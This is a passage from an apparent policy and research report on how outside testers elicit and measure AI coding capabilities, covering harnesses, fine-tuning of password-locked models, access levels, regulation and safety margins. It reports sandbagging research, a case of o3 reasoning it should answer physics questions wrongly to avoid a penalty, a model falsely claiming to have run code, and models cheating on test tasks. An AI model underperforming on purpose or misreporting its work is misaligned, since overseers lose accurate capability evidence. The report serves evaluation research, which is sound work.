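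A tester can try several harnesses in case one suits the model poorly. Some developers have started to publish scores from more than one harness. Thangarajah and colleagues cite the makers of Qwen3-Coder-Next, who also found that skill transferred poorly between harnesses, and recommend that every published score come with at least one from a harness the model did not train in. For a coding trigger, the highest score is the relevant one, because a developer will use whichever harness works best.

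### Fine-tuning as elicitation

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it can bring out abilities that no known prompt reaches. The tester needs computing power and either the model's weights or an interface through which the developer tunes the model on the tester's data. The tester also needs either correct solutions for the model to imitate or a reliable grader for reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely.

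Checking whether this works is hard because nobody knows a model's true ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore hid an ability they could measure. They trained a model to give good answers when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover, and they tried to reach that score without the password.

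For coding, the researchers locked a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and used short programming problems. On tasks with long answers, such as code and mathematics, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains much less information. When the example solutions came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the score the model reached with the password, however many examples the researchers supplied.

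Reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability without any examples, but only if the locked model already succeeded sometimes. When a model almost never solved a mathematics problem, training had almost no successes to reinforce. One of the methods used 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 in total. That many attempts are cheap for short programs, but for agent tasks they would cost about $690,000 at the $21.60 per attempt in the modest budget described earlier.

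Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) also studied whether testers could recover abilities hidden in this way. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, later used a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They found that one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every locked model, but demonstrations of tasks on which the model already performed normally did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that examples from one locked subject often unlocked others, while examples from a subject that had never been locked did little.

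A tester therefore needs correct solutions to the kind of task on which the model is underperforming. These are easy to find for a bug fix that takes an hour, but there may be very few for research that takes experts weeks. If the model can do better than the people who write the solutions, there may be no good examples for it to learn from.

The experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. Researchers had trained the hidden ability into these models shortly before looking for it, whereas an ability that a model has never shown may be harder to bring out. The locked models also represent models that underperform deliberately, but a model that does so for its own reasons might resist training in ways that a password-locked model does not.

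A 2026 successor looks for hidden behaviours instead of hidden abilities. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained only a small share of the adjustable parameters and compared the result with full training:

recovered share = behaviour score after partial tuning / behaviour score after full tuning

Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code it hasn't run, though ordinary test prompts don't reveal this. When 5% of the parameters were trained, the recovered share was 0.64 for this habit and zero for two behaviours the model was not known to have. Unusually fast learning can be a sign that the model already had a behaviour. Kane and colleagues suggest that developers could adapt existing tuning interfaces, such as OpenAI's, to let auditors run this test without seeing the weights. They have not tried the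 test in a realistic audit, and a test for coding ability would need separate evidence.

### When a developer tunes its own model

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, provide rare evidence of how much a developer can gain by fine-tuning its own model. To test how capable a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget could make gpt-oss, they used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods. For cybersecurity, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on 264 hacking challenges, giving it access to a command line and the web.

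The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues also tried imitation of successful runs, repeated attempts and a harness that chose the best of several possible next steps. None of these added more than four points or brought gpt-oss to the level of o3, a stronger OpenAI model. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as bad time management and giving up too early, that the hacking challenges did little to fix.

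The Qwen models gained far more than gpt-oss. SWE-Lego's fine-tune raised Qwen3-32B from 29.0% to 52.6% in OpenHands. Gpt-oss probably had less to gain from further training because it had already been trained extensively for agent work. The comparison is loose, since the gpt-oss result concerns hacking and the Qwen result concerns software repair.

Leading coding models have presumably had at least as much of this training as gpt-oss. If so, an outsider without a tuning interface may lose only a few points on tasks like these. OpenAI's researchers similarly left self-improvement out of the experiment partly because they thought more fine-tuning was unlikely to help much with AI research. But they did not test that prediction, which was about one model in 2025.

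Prompting can also produce part of the improvement. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 42.8% of tasks in Claude Code, 48.2% when it first had to write a plan, and 55.8% with both a plan and the fine-tune. An outsider who could only change the prompt would have gained 5.4 of the 13 percentage points.

### How far internal models are ahead

Developers use their best models internally before they release them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the research institute IAPS, lists some of the known intervals between internal use and release. The last row below combines the release date with the date of METR's (2026) observations on an early snapshot.

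| Model | Earliest known use or test | Public announcement | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | March 2023 | About six months |
| GPT-5 | METR's access, three weeks before release | August 2025 | At least three weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use from 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Six weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR's observations of 23 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | At least 47 days |

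The figures for GPT-5 and Mythos 5.2 are minimums, because the companies must have had the models before METR did. Most testers couldn't use Mythos Preview even after it was announced, because Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Claude Fable 5, the first model of that class for general use, came out on 9 June, 15 weeks after Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally.

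A company's lead in weeks is an imperfect measure of its lead in ability, because an early snapshot may be weaker than the finished model and the company may spend much of the interval on safety testing. But METR judged the early Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, so testers who had only Fable 5.1 during those weeks were measuring a clearly weaker model.

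The lead may now be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026, Axios) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, say the models have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that staff are discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

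OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. In the responses Mills reports, neither company disputes that the stronger models exist. However, the sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" doesn't measure the difference. The best public evidence comes from mathematics, where unreleased models from both companies have produced major proofs, but it doesn't show how large the lead is in coding.

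Delaney and colleagues describe a commercial reason the lead might grow. A company may hesitate to release a model that speeds up AI research, because its competitors would benefit too. A coding trigger is meant to detect this kind of model. If companies stopped releasing such models, tests of public models would fall further behind with each new generation and might never catch up.

### What skill can close and what needs access

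To separate the two, let D(all) be the developer's best score with any of its models, D(shared) its best score with the models the tester also has, and T the tester's best score. Then

elicitation gap = [D(all) − D(shared)] + [D(shared) − T]

The first bracket is the advantage of having models the tester lacks. The second comes from harness, budget and skill with the same models.

Published Terminal-Bench 3.0 scores give a rough idea of the sizes of the two brackets for a tester who had Claude Fable 5 shortly before Claude Opus 5 came out. Anthropic reports 44.4% for Opus 5 and 33.7% for Fable 5, and the independent score for Fable 5 is 33.8%. The first bracket is then 10.7 points and the second is practically zero. This assumes that Anthropic's internal version of Opus 5 was already as good as the released one. It also treats published scores as the best each side could do, so a powerful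 private harness or a much larger budget would make the second bracket bigger.

Better testing can reduce the second bracket. Testers can try several harnesses, read the logs for format errors and filtered requests, and ask the model for a plan before any code. With a tuning interface and a few correct solutions, they can also check whether the model has abilities that prompting doesn't bring out. They can't copy a private harness or fine-tune they have never seen, though the evidence suggests that these usually add only a few points on ordinary coding tasks.

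However skilled they are, outside testers cannot make up for having a weaker model. Even OpenAI did not manage to tune gpt-oss to the level of o3. Testers have to get the newer model, work inside the company as METR has done at Anthropic, or rely on what the developer discloses.

Disclosure could at least reveal the size of the lead. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies report benchmark scores for their internal models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The update rule matters because Mythos Preview went from internal use to announcement in 42 days, a period that a quarterly report could have missed. The scores would still come from the developer, and outsiders without the model could not rerun the benchmarks.

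## What access outside testers are given, and what rules require

Developers largely control how much of their best coding performance outside testers can see, because they decide what to share. Before a release, testers have usually had between a few days and three weeks to query the new model with their own harnesses. Some rules now cover models that companies use only internally, but none in force in Europe or the United States clearly entitles an outside tester to a developer's private harness or to a compute budget as large as the developer's.

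### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides testers' access into what they can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

Testers' access to a model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Grey-box access also gives the tester a limited view of the model's internal state and lets them fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access gives full access to the internals and lets the tester define the goal of the fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues combine these types of access with the information and time testers get to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each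 of which includes everything in the levels below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, versions from different points in training, a helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, choice of sampling method, probabilities of output tokens | Full view of the internals, fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines |
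| How the developer runs it | System prompt, and which permissions, tools and scaffolds the model has | Tool configurations, settings used when the model runs | Architecture of the harness |
| Internal evaluations | Brief statements about results and elicitation techniques | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

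AL1 already removes several of the coding-test errors described earlier. Testers could switch off filters like those that redirected about a fifth of Claude Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials. The chain of thought can help them tell a refusal from a real lack of ability, and four weeks is long enough to try several harnesses.

AL2 would let the tester fine-tune the model on a few correct solutions, the method that recovered hidden coding ability in password-locked models. Token probabilities are probably less useful for testing coding agents. They allow a more precise estimate from fewer samples when the answer is short, but an agent's success depends on a long series of commands and their results.

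At AL3, the tester could read the developer's internal evaluation reports, which would show what scores the developer had reached and how. The tester could then compare those scores with its own to estimate the elicitation gap directly.

Testers get details of the developer's harness only at AL3, and even then they get a description, not the software itself. A tester who learns how the developer builds prompts and manages the agent loop still has to rebuild the harness before the test period ends. The description also covers the deployed harness, so it might not include an experimental one, like the harness Anthropic tried on kernels.

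The access levels don't specify a compute budget. Charnock and colleagues note that testers benefit from more resources, and that limits on query rates can leave them with too few runs for a statistically significant result. But two testers could both have AL3 access, the highest level, while one uses a thousand times as much compute per task as the other, so AL3 access doesn't rule out under-elicitation.

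Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible, because they think it carries little security risk and existing safeguards can probably handle the remaining risk. Companies have provided fine-tuning, sampling controls and token probabilities on various occasions. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

### Testing windows before release

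In practice, testers have often had much less than 20 business days. The table shows the access periods that Charnock and colleagues report for two Claude models, along with METR's access to three later ones.

| Model | Outside tester | Access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | External evaluators | One week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute | A week or less |
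| GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | About two weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | At least 47 days |

Running the tests is rarely the slowest part of an evaluation. Suppose a tester has a model attempt each of 100 tasks five times, and each attempt lasts 45 minutes, the average for Claude Fable 5.2 on one index. The attempts add up to 375 hours, but they finish in less than eight hours if 50 run at a time.

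Finding a flaw in the test takes longer. In the CORE-Bench case, about a week passed before an outside researcher pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in another harness, and by then a tester with one week of access would have lost the model. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new methods, build a custom harness or repeat failed tests. Very long tasks may not fit in the access period at all, since the 16 agents that wrote a C compiler worked for two weeks.

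A short test just before release also comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, an independent evaluator, argues that such tests miss risks that arise earlier, during internal use. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to work inside developers, but Claude Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use support the argument.

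### What METR took on trust

METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a two-week window and is unusually well documented. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November and a second one on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI said the second version was final. The next day it warned METR that a bug might have affected that version and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected all the results in its report after this warning, except those it labels as coming from the early version. It sent OpenAI a draft of the report on 14 November.

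METR also sent OpenAI a list of questions about things it could not check from outside. METR summarises the answers next to the assumptions they support.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or mislead the evaluation | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
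| The model was not far better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | METR's measurements fitted the trend expected from growth in training compute, and OpenAI saw no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed |
| METR's results agreed with the evidence inside OpenAI | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically |
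| The model had no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage evidence, safety or security | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and some human oversight applied to any security-critical task |
| The assumptions behind METR's 20-hour upper limit on near-future time horizons were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

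The third row matters most for the elicitation gap, but "drastically" is vague enough to allow a sizeable gain. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Suppose a private harness would have raised the estimate by 48%, to four hours. The new estimate would be well inside the interval, and OpenAI could honestly have regarded the gain as less than drastic, but it would have taken the model past a trigger set at three and a half hours. The statement also covers only techniques that OpenAI already knew about, so it gives no assurance about ones it had never tried.

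METR had some evidence of its own that it wasn't missing much of the model's performance. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. The model did worse in OpenAI's public Codex harness, with an estimated time horizon of under an hour, although METR could not use exactly the same tasks. METR could not test private tools itself and had to rely on OpenAI's word about them.

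The evaluation took place under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential material, and it says the review did not lead it to change its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

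### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, a tester needs "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard also recommends that testers get system prompts, information about training and existing internal evaluation results where relevant, and be able to fine-tune a model if its users can.

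How much access is sufficient depends on the claim. Ordinary access is enough to report a public model's time horizon in a public harness. To claim that nobody at the company can reach a coding trigger, a tester would also need the company's internal models and its best harness. A tester with less access can still follow the standard by making a narrower claim, but a government reading the report has to notice how narrow the claim is.

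AEF-1 also covers conflicts of interest, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these provisions are full of loopholes. The AEF-1 checklist records whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left such a company or have a job offer from one. When METR assessed Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's published disclosures.

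His objection about future access is more relevant to elicitation. Testers depend on developers for access to the next model, so they have a reason not to upset them. If a developer would prefer a low score, a tester can produce one without dishonesty by stopping elicitation early. Rules about employment and ownership do little to prevent this.

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations called for much more access in a letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want outside evaluators working inside the companies to have the same systems, data and tools as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. This would include a private harness if the company's own risk assessors use it, but might not include the best harness if only the research teams have it. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November,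 but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

### What the rules reach

Legal and political commitments differ in which parts of the elicitation gap they could help to close.

| Rule | Private harness | Developer's compute budget | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Not clearly | Evaluators get adequate resources, which need not match the developer's | Yes, through testing before release and reports on internal use |
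| Draft EU rules on the Commission's access | Probably, through employee-level access | Unclear | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Only as far as the developer's reports describe it | Only as far as the developer's reports describe it | Yes, through the developer's reports |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, if the developer volunteers them |

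#### Europe

Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, and the Code does not explain what each involves. It does give a figure for time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The week that testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about a quarter of that.

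The Code also requires signatories to reduce the risk of under-elicitation and to give evaluation teams adequate resources and, where appropriate, past evaluation results. For monitoring after release, external evaluators should get the model versions with the fewest safety measures, along with those models' chains of thought.

Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum the Code requires and AL3 as going beyond the current state of the art. On that reading, a company could comply without describing its harness's architecture to outsiders. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, and a regulator could decide that testing without the developer's usual tools carries too high a risk of under-elicitation.

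The European Commission may get stronger powers for its own evaluations. The AI Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, welcomed draft rules that would specify what this access includes: model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, inspection of the system's state and every level of access that a provider gives its own employees. The last item should cover any private harness that a company's engineers use. But these powers would belong to the Commission, so an independent evaluator such as METR could not use them for its own tests. The European Commission's *Call for participants* also asks experts to advise its AI Office on evaluations inside companies.

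#### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act cover developers' internal use of models, including those that outside testers usually can't access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* explains that both laws, like the EU Code, require developers to make and carry out plans for managing the risks of internal use, and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risks.

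The same guide describes one type of report that would satisfy all three, which a company would write whenever it begins to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. For a coding trigger, such a report could give much earlier notice than a test at release. Its usefulness would depend on whether the company includes coding scores and states the harness and token budget used to produce them.

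#### The federal government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for giving the government access to "covered frontier models". The access would last "for a period of up to 30 days" before the date the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners.

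Thirty days is therefore the maximum, and a company could offer less. The period ends when selected partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company keeps a model entirely to itself, there is no planned release to count from. Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies, but the order doesn't require them to. The order also rules out using this section of it to create a mandatory licensing or approval system.

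The order is about "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model could be excellent at AI research and remain below the threshold. The two abilities probably overlap a lot, since finding and exploiting software flaws also takes strong coding skills. The threshold will come from a classified benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check on errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities assess the process. They could also examine whether the classified tests elicit enough of a model's ability, which nobody outside government can currently judge.

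Agencies had 60 days to design the framework, but it was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). Conner asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's AI Security Institute could lose pre-release access to them. The non-profit Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

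On 29 September the White House also published an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It centres on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord is voluntary, and Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

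The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These auditors could get more access to the companies than most testers have had. However, an audit of safety controls would not necessarily include finding the model's best coding performance unless the assignment required it.

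### Why developers limit access

Developers' main concern is that secrets could leak. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can work out details of a model's size and architecture from its token probabilities. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator might carry know-how between the companies it works with, and METR, for example, has worked with five competing developers. This risk is especially relevant to private harnesses, because a good design is easy to remember.

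Technical measures can reduce these risks. A developer can let testers fine-tune a model or examine parts of its internal state through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. It can also have them work on site with temporary accounts, limit their access to what they need and record everything they open. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts, including some from leading developers, to work out such arrangements in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*.

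The same approach could work for a harness. A tester could submit tasks to the developer's private harness and get back the results without seeing the source code. The logs would have to leave out the harness's instructions to the model, which would make it harder to spot cheating, but the tester would learn how much the harness adds to the score. This would be more useful for measuring the elicitation gap than the written description that AL3 provides.

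Confidentiality agreements are the usual legal protection, but they can keep findings from the public. If a tester learns from private information that a model has reached a coding trigger, the agreement may let the developer stop the tester from saying so. An agreement could include an exception for reporting such a result to the government.

Staff time is another constraint. Someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often in the busiest weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate and using standard terms such as AEF-1 to shorten negotiations. This would help, but some security measures add work. For example, secure enclaves, which let two parties compute on protected data, require both to be online at the same time.

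Developers also want to decide how much to involve outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and bring in missing expertise "where appropriate". Under that approach, a company confident in its own coding tests might see little need for an outside one.

Release schedules are harder to work around. A longer test can delay a product, and the model may change so much during testing that the results no longer apply, as nearly happened with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access or more information can partly make up for a short testing period, but they say testers typically need more time to use either.

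Starting evaluations earlier would avoid some of the conflict. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had six weeks of internal use, or about 30 business days. An evaluation lasting 20 business days that began after the first two weeks would have finished by the announcement. But the tester would have been testing a model that was still changing, and would have had to repeat some tests on the final version.

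## How testers estimate the performance they did not see

To conclude from a test score that a model is still below a coding trigger, a tester has to argue that a better setup would not raise the model to that trigger. Testers usually fix failures that have little to do with ability, then leave a margin for whatever they missed. This has become harder because newer models sometimes cheat on the tasks, which makes scores too high instead of too low.

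### METR's guidelines

In 2024 METR published example guidelines for estimating what a model could do with a moderate amount of further elicitation. The tester improves the setup on a development set of tasks and then measures the model on a separate test set, so that tuning the setup to particular tasks doesn't inflate the score.

1. The tester gives the model the best available harness and at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools.
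2. The tester runs the development tasks, reads the transcripts and sorts the failures by cause.
3. The tester fixes the main causes and repeats the process. It can end once no spurious failures remain and the tester has dealt with the other major causes, or with the five biggest if fixing those only brings up new ones.
4. The tester runs the test set and reads every run that fell short of the best possible score.
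5. The tester repairs the spurious failures or counts them as successes, and leaves the real ones as failures.

| Type of failure | Example | What happens to it on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off part of the task instructions | The tester repairs it or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | It stays a failure if work on the development set didn't fix it |
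| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | The tester can treat it as spurious, or try a general fix on the development set and accept the failures that remain |

Tradeoffs are easy to fix for one task, but the fix may do harm in others. For example, telling the agent to check less would help in the example above but cause mistakes in other tasks. A model's bad habit counts as spurious if it keeps recurring in the same direction and an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it.

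Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 test tasks, and the transcripts show that 15 of the 60 failures are spurious. Counting all 15 as successes gives

(40 + 15) / 100 = 55%

This is probably too high, because the model would have failed some of those tasks anyway. It passed 47% of the 85 tasks that had no spurious failure. At that rate it would pass about seven of the 15 after a repair, and its total would be 47%. The total would be lower still if spurious failures mostly affect long tasks, where more can go wrong. A tester who wants an upper bound can use 55% and avoid paying for the reruns. But if the trigger is at 50%, the two estimates fall on opposite sides of it, and the 15 reruns would be worth paying for.

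The guidelines also list warning signs. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the tester tuned the setup too closely. If the score drops noticeably after the tester excludes or repeats some runs, someone may be gaming the result.

At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. They don't have to rule out that another team might find a way after trying 100 strategies. "Dramatically" is about as vague as "drastically" was in OpenAI's assurance to METR about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

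METR called these recommendations informed guesses. It had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed that the types of failure behave as described. It suggested testing the declarations afterwards by asking a second team to beat the first team's score or by comparing the projected performance with what agents later achieved.

### What METR does now

By mid-2026 METR still used a small development set and a larger test set, but its elicitation consisted mainly of choosing a harness and fixing spurious failures. Under the guidelines, testers were supposed to train models in instruction-following and tool use, but commercial models now come with that training. The guidelines were also based on the expectation that companies would have significantly better agents than METR's, but when METR later tested Claude Code and Codex, it found no clear advantage over its own agents.

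METR runs each test task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. In theory this takes a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspicious runs. Language models and keyword searches help flag possible cheating, and several people then check the flagged runs. METR also checks whether the agents had enough tokens.

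METR no longer bases its conclusions about the newest models on a score alone. It rated Claude Mythos 5.2 well above Fable 5.1 mainly because of strong performance on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and what Anthropic disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. This conclusion also depends on what the developer chose to disclose, whereas the declaration in the 2024 guidelines covered only what the testers themselves knew about elicitation.

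### How large a safety margin

A safety margin is the distance a tester keeps between the measured result and the trigger, to allow for better elicitation. With time horizons it is natural to use a factor:

upper bound = upper end of the statistical interval × elicitation factor

Suppose a tester measures a horizon of 10 hours, with an interval from 6 to 16, and thinks that better elicitation could add 50%. Adding 50% to the top of the interval gives an upper bound of 24 hours. If the trigger is at 20 hours, the tester can't rule out that the model has reached it. A tester who added 50% only to the central estimate would get 15 hours and wrongly report that the model was safely below the trigger.

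Choosing the factor is difficult. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to put different techniques on one scale. It introduced the compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would improve performance as much as a given technique does. Suppose a new tool raises a model's score from 40% to 55%. If a model would need eight times the training compute to score 55% without the tool, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 8.

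Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These numbers are now mostly out of date because developers have built tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models, so a tester who buys access already gets much of the benefit. A technique's gain also depends on the task, so a tester can't simply multiply the gains of several techniques to get a margin.

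In *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024), METR tried to measure the margin for agents. OpenAI's continued training of GPT-4 raised its success rate on METR's tasks by about 26 percentage points, roughly as much as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own changes to the agent added about 8 points, which was not statistically significant. An outside tester who had based the margin on their own failed attempts to improve the model would have set the margin far too small.

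### Forecasting better elicitation

A margin also has to hold until the next test, so its size should depend on how much elicitation will improve by then. Early in 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted that by the start of 2026, agents with little elicitation would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored about 80% both in Anthropic's tests and with CAISI's basic agent loop. The forecast was a little too high for the best agents and far too low for simple ones, so a margin based on its 33-point gap would have been much too wide.

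Testers can also ask people who know the developer's tools, as Anthropic did when it surveyed 16 of its staff about Opus 4.6. Eleven thought the model was unlikely to replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of improvements to elicitation and scaffolding. Three thought it was likely to with those improvements, and two thought it already could.

The last five backed away from their answers in the follow-up interviews, some because they had applied a different standard. This weakens their original answers as evidence, but it also suggests that the question was easy to misread, and some of the other eleven may have wrongly answered no for that reason. Following up with only the five could lower the count but not raise it, so a fairer check would also put the follow-up questions to some of those who had answered no.

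One advantage of the survey over an outside test is that respondents can take into account private harnesses and unreleased tools. But it collects the opinions of a small group employed by the company being assessed, and outsiders can't repeat it without the company's cooperation.

### People's limits and the model's own behaviour

So far the margin has covered what people can get out of a model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates an upper limit on what people could achieve by prompting, tuning or equipping a model. Generalization-bounding elicitation does the same for what the model itself might do if real use brings out behaviour that stayed hidden in the test.

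The argument for human-bounding elicitation compares the testers' labour and skill with those of the people they stand in for. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who try to misuse a model in place of lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists, and each is probably more skilled, so if the contractors fail, the terrorists should too. This argument works poorly for a coding trigger, because the tester has to stand in for the developer's own engineers.

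Even a sound argument of this kind holds only while the model and the tools around it stay the same, so Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation as harnesses and training methods improve.

Generalization-bounding elicitation must account for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer can prompt a helpful-only model and argue that the model's training removed most reasons to underperform and that the remaining ones are unlikely. Or it can fine-tune the model on the type of task being tested. It then has to show that a model that would sandbag on the test tasks would also sandbag on the training tasks, and that the training would remove this behavior.

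Either part of the fine-tuning argument can fail. If a tester trains a model on five of ten tasks and the model sandbags on only one of the other five, no training will target that sandbagging. Training on human solutions may also fail to bring out a model's best work. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. An agent that learned to copy people might therefore do worse than one that used its own approach.

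When Redwood Research published the post, its author didn't think models were capable of targeted sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite a later case in which OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a good result would bring a penalty. One example doesn't show that this is common, but testers can no longer assume that models are unable to think of it. An unexpected drop below the trend of earlier models would still be a useful warning if the trend is smooth enough for a drop to stand out.

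### When cheating inflates the score

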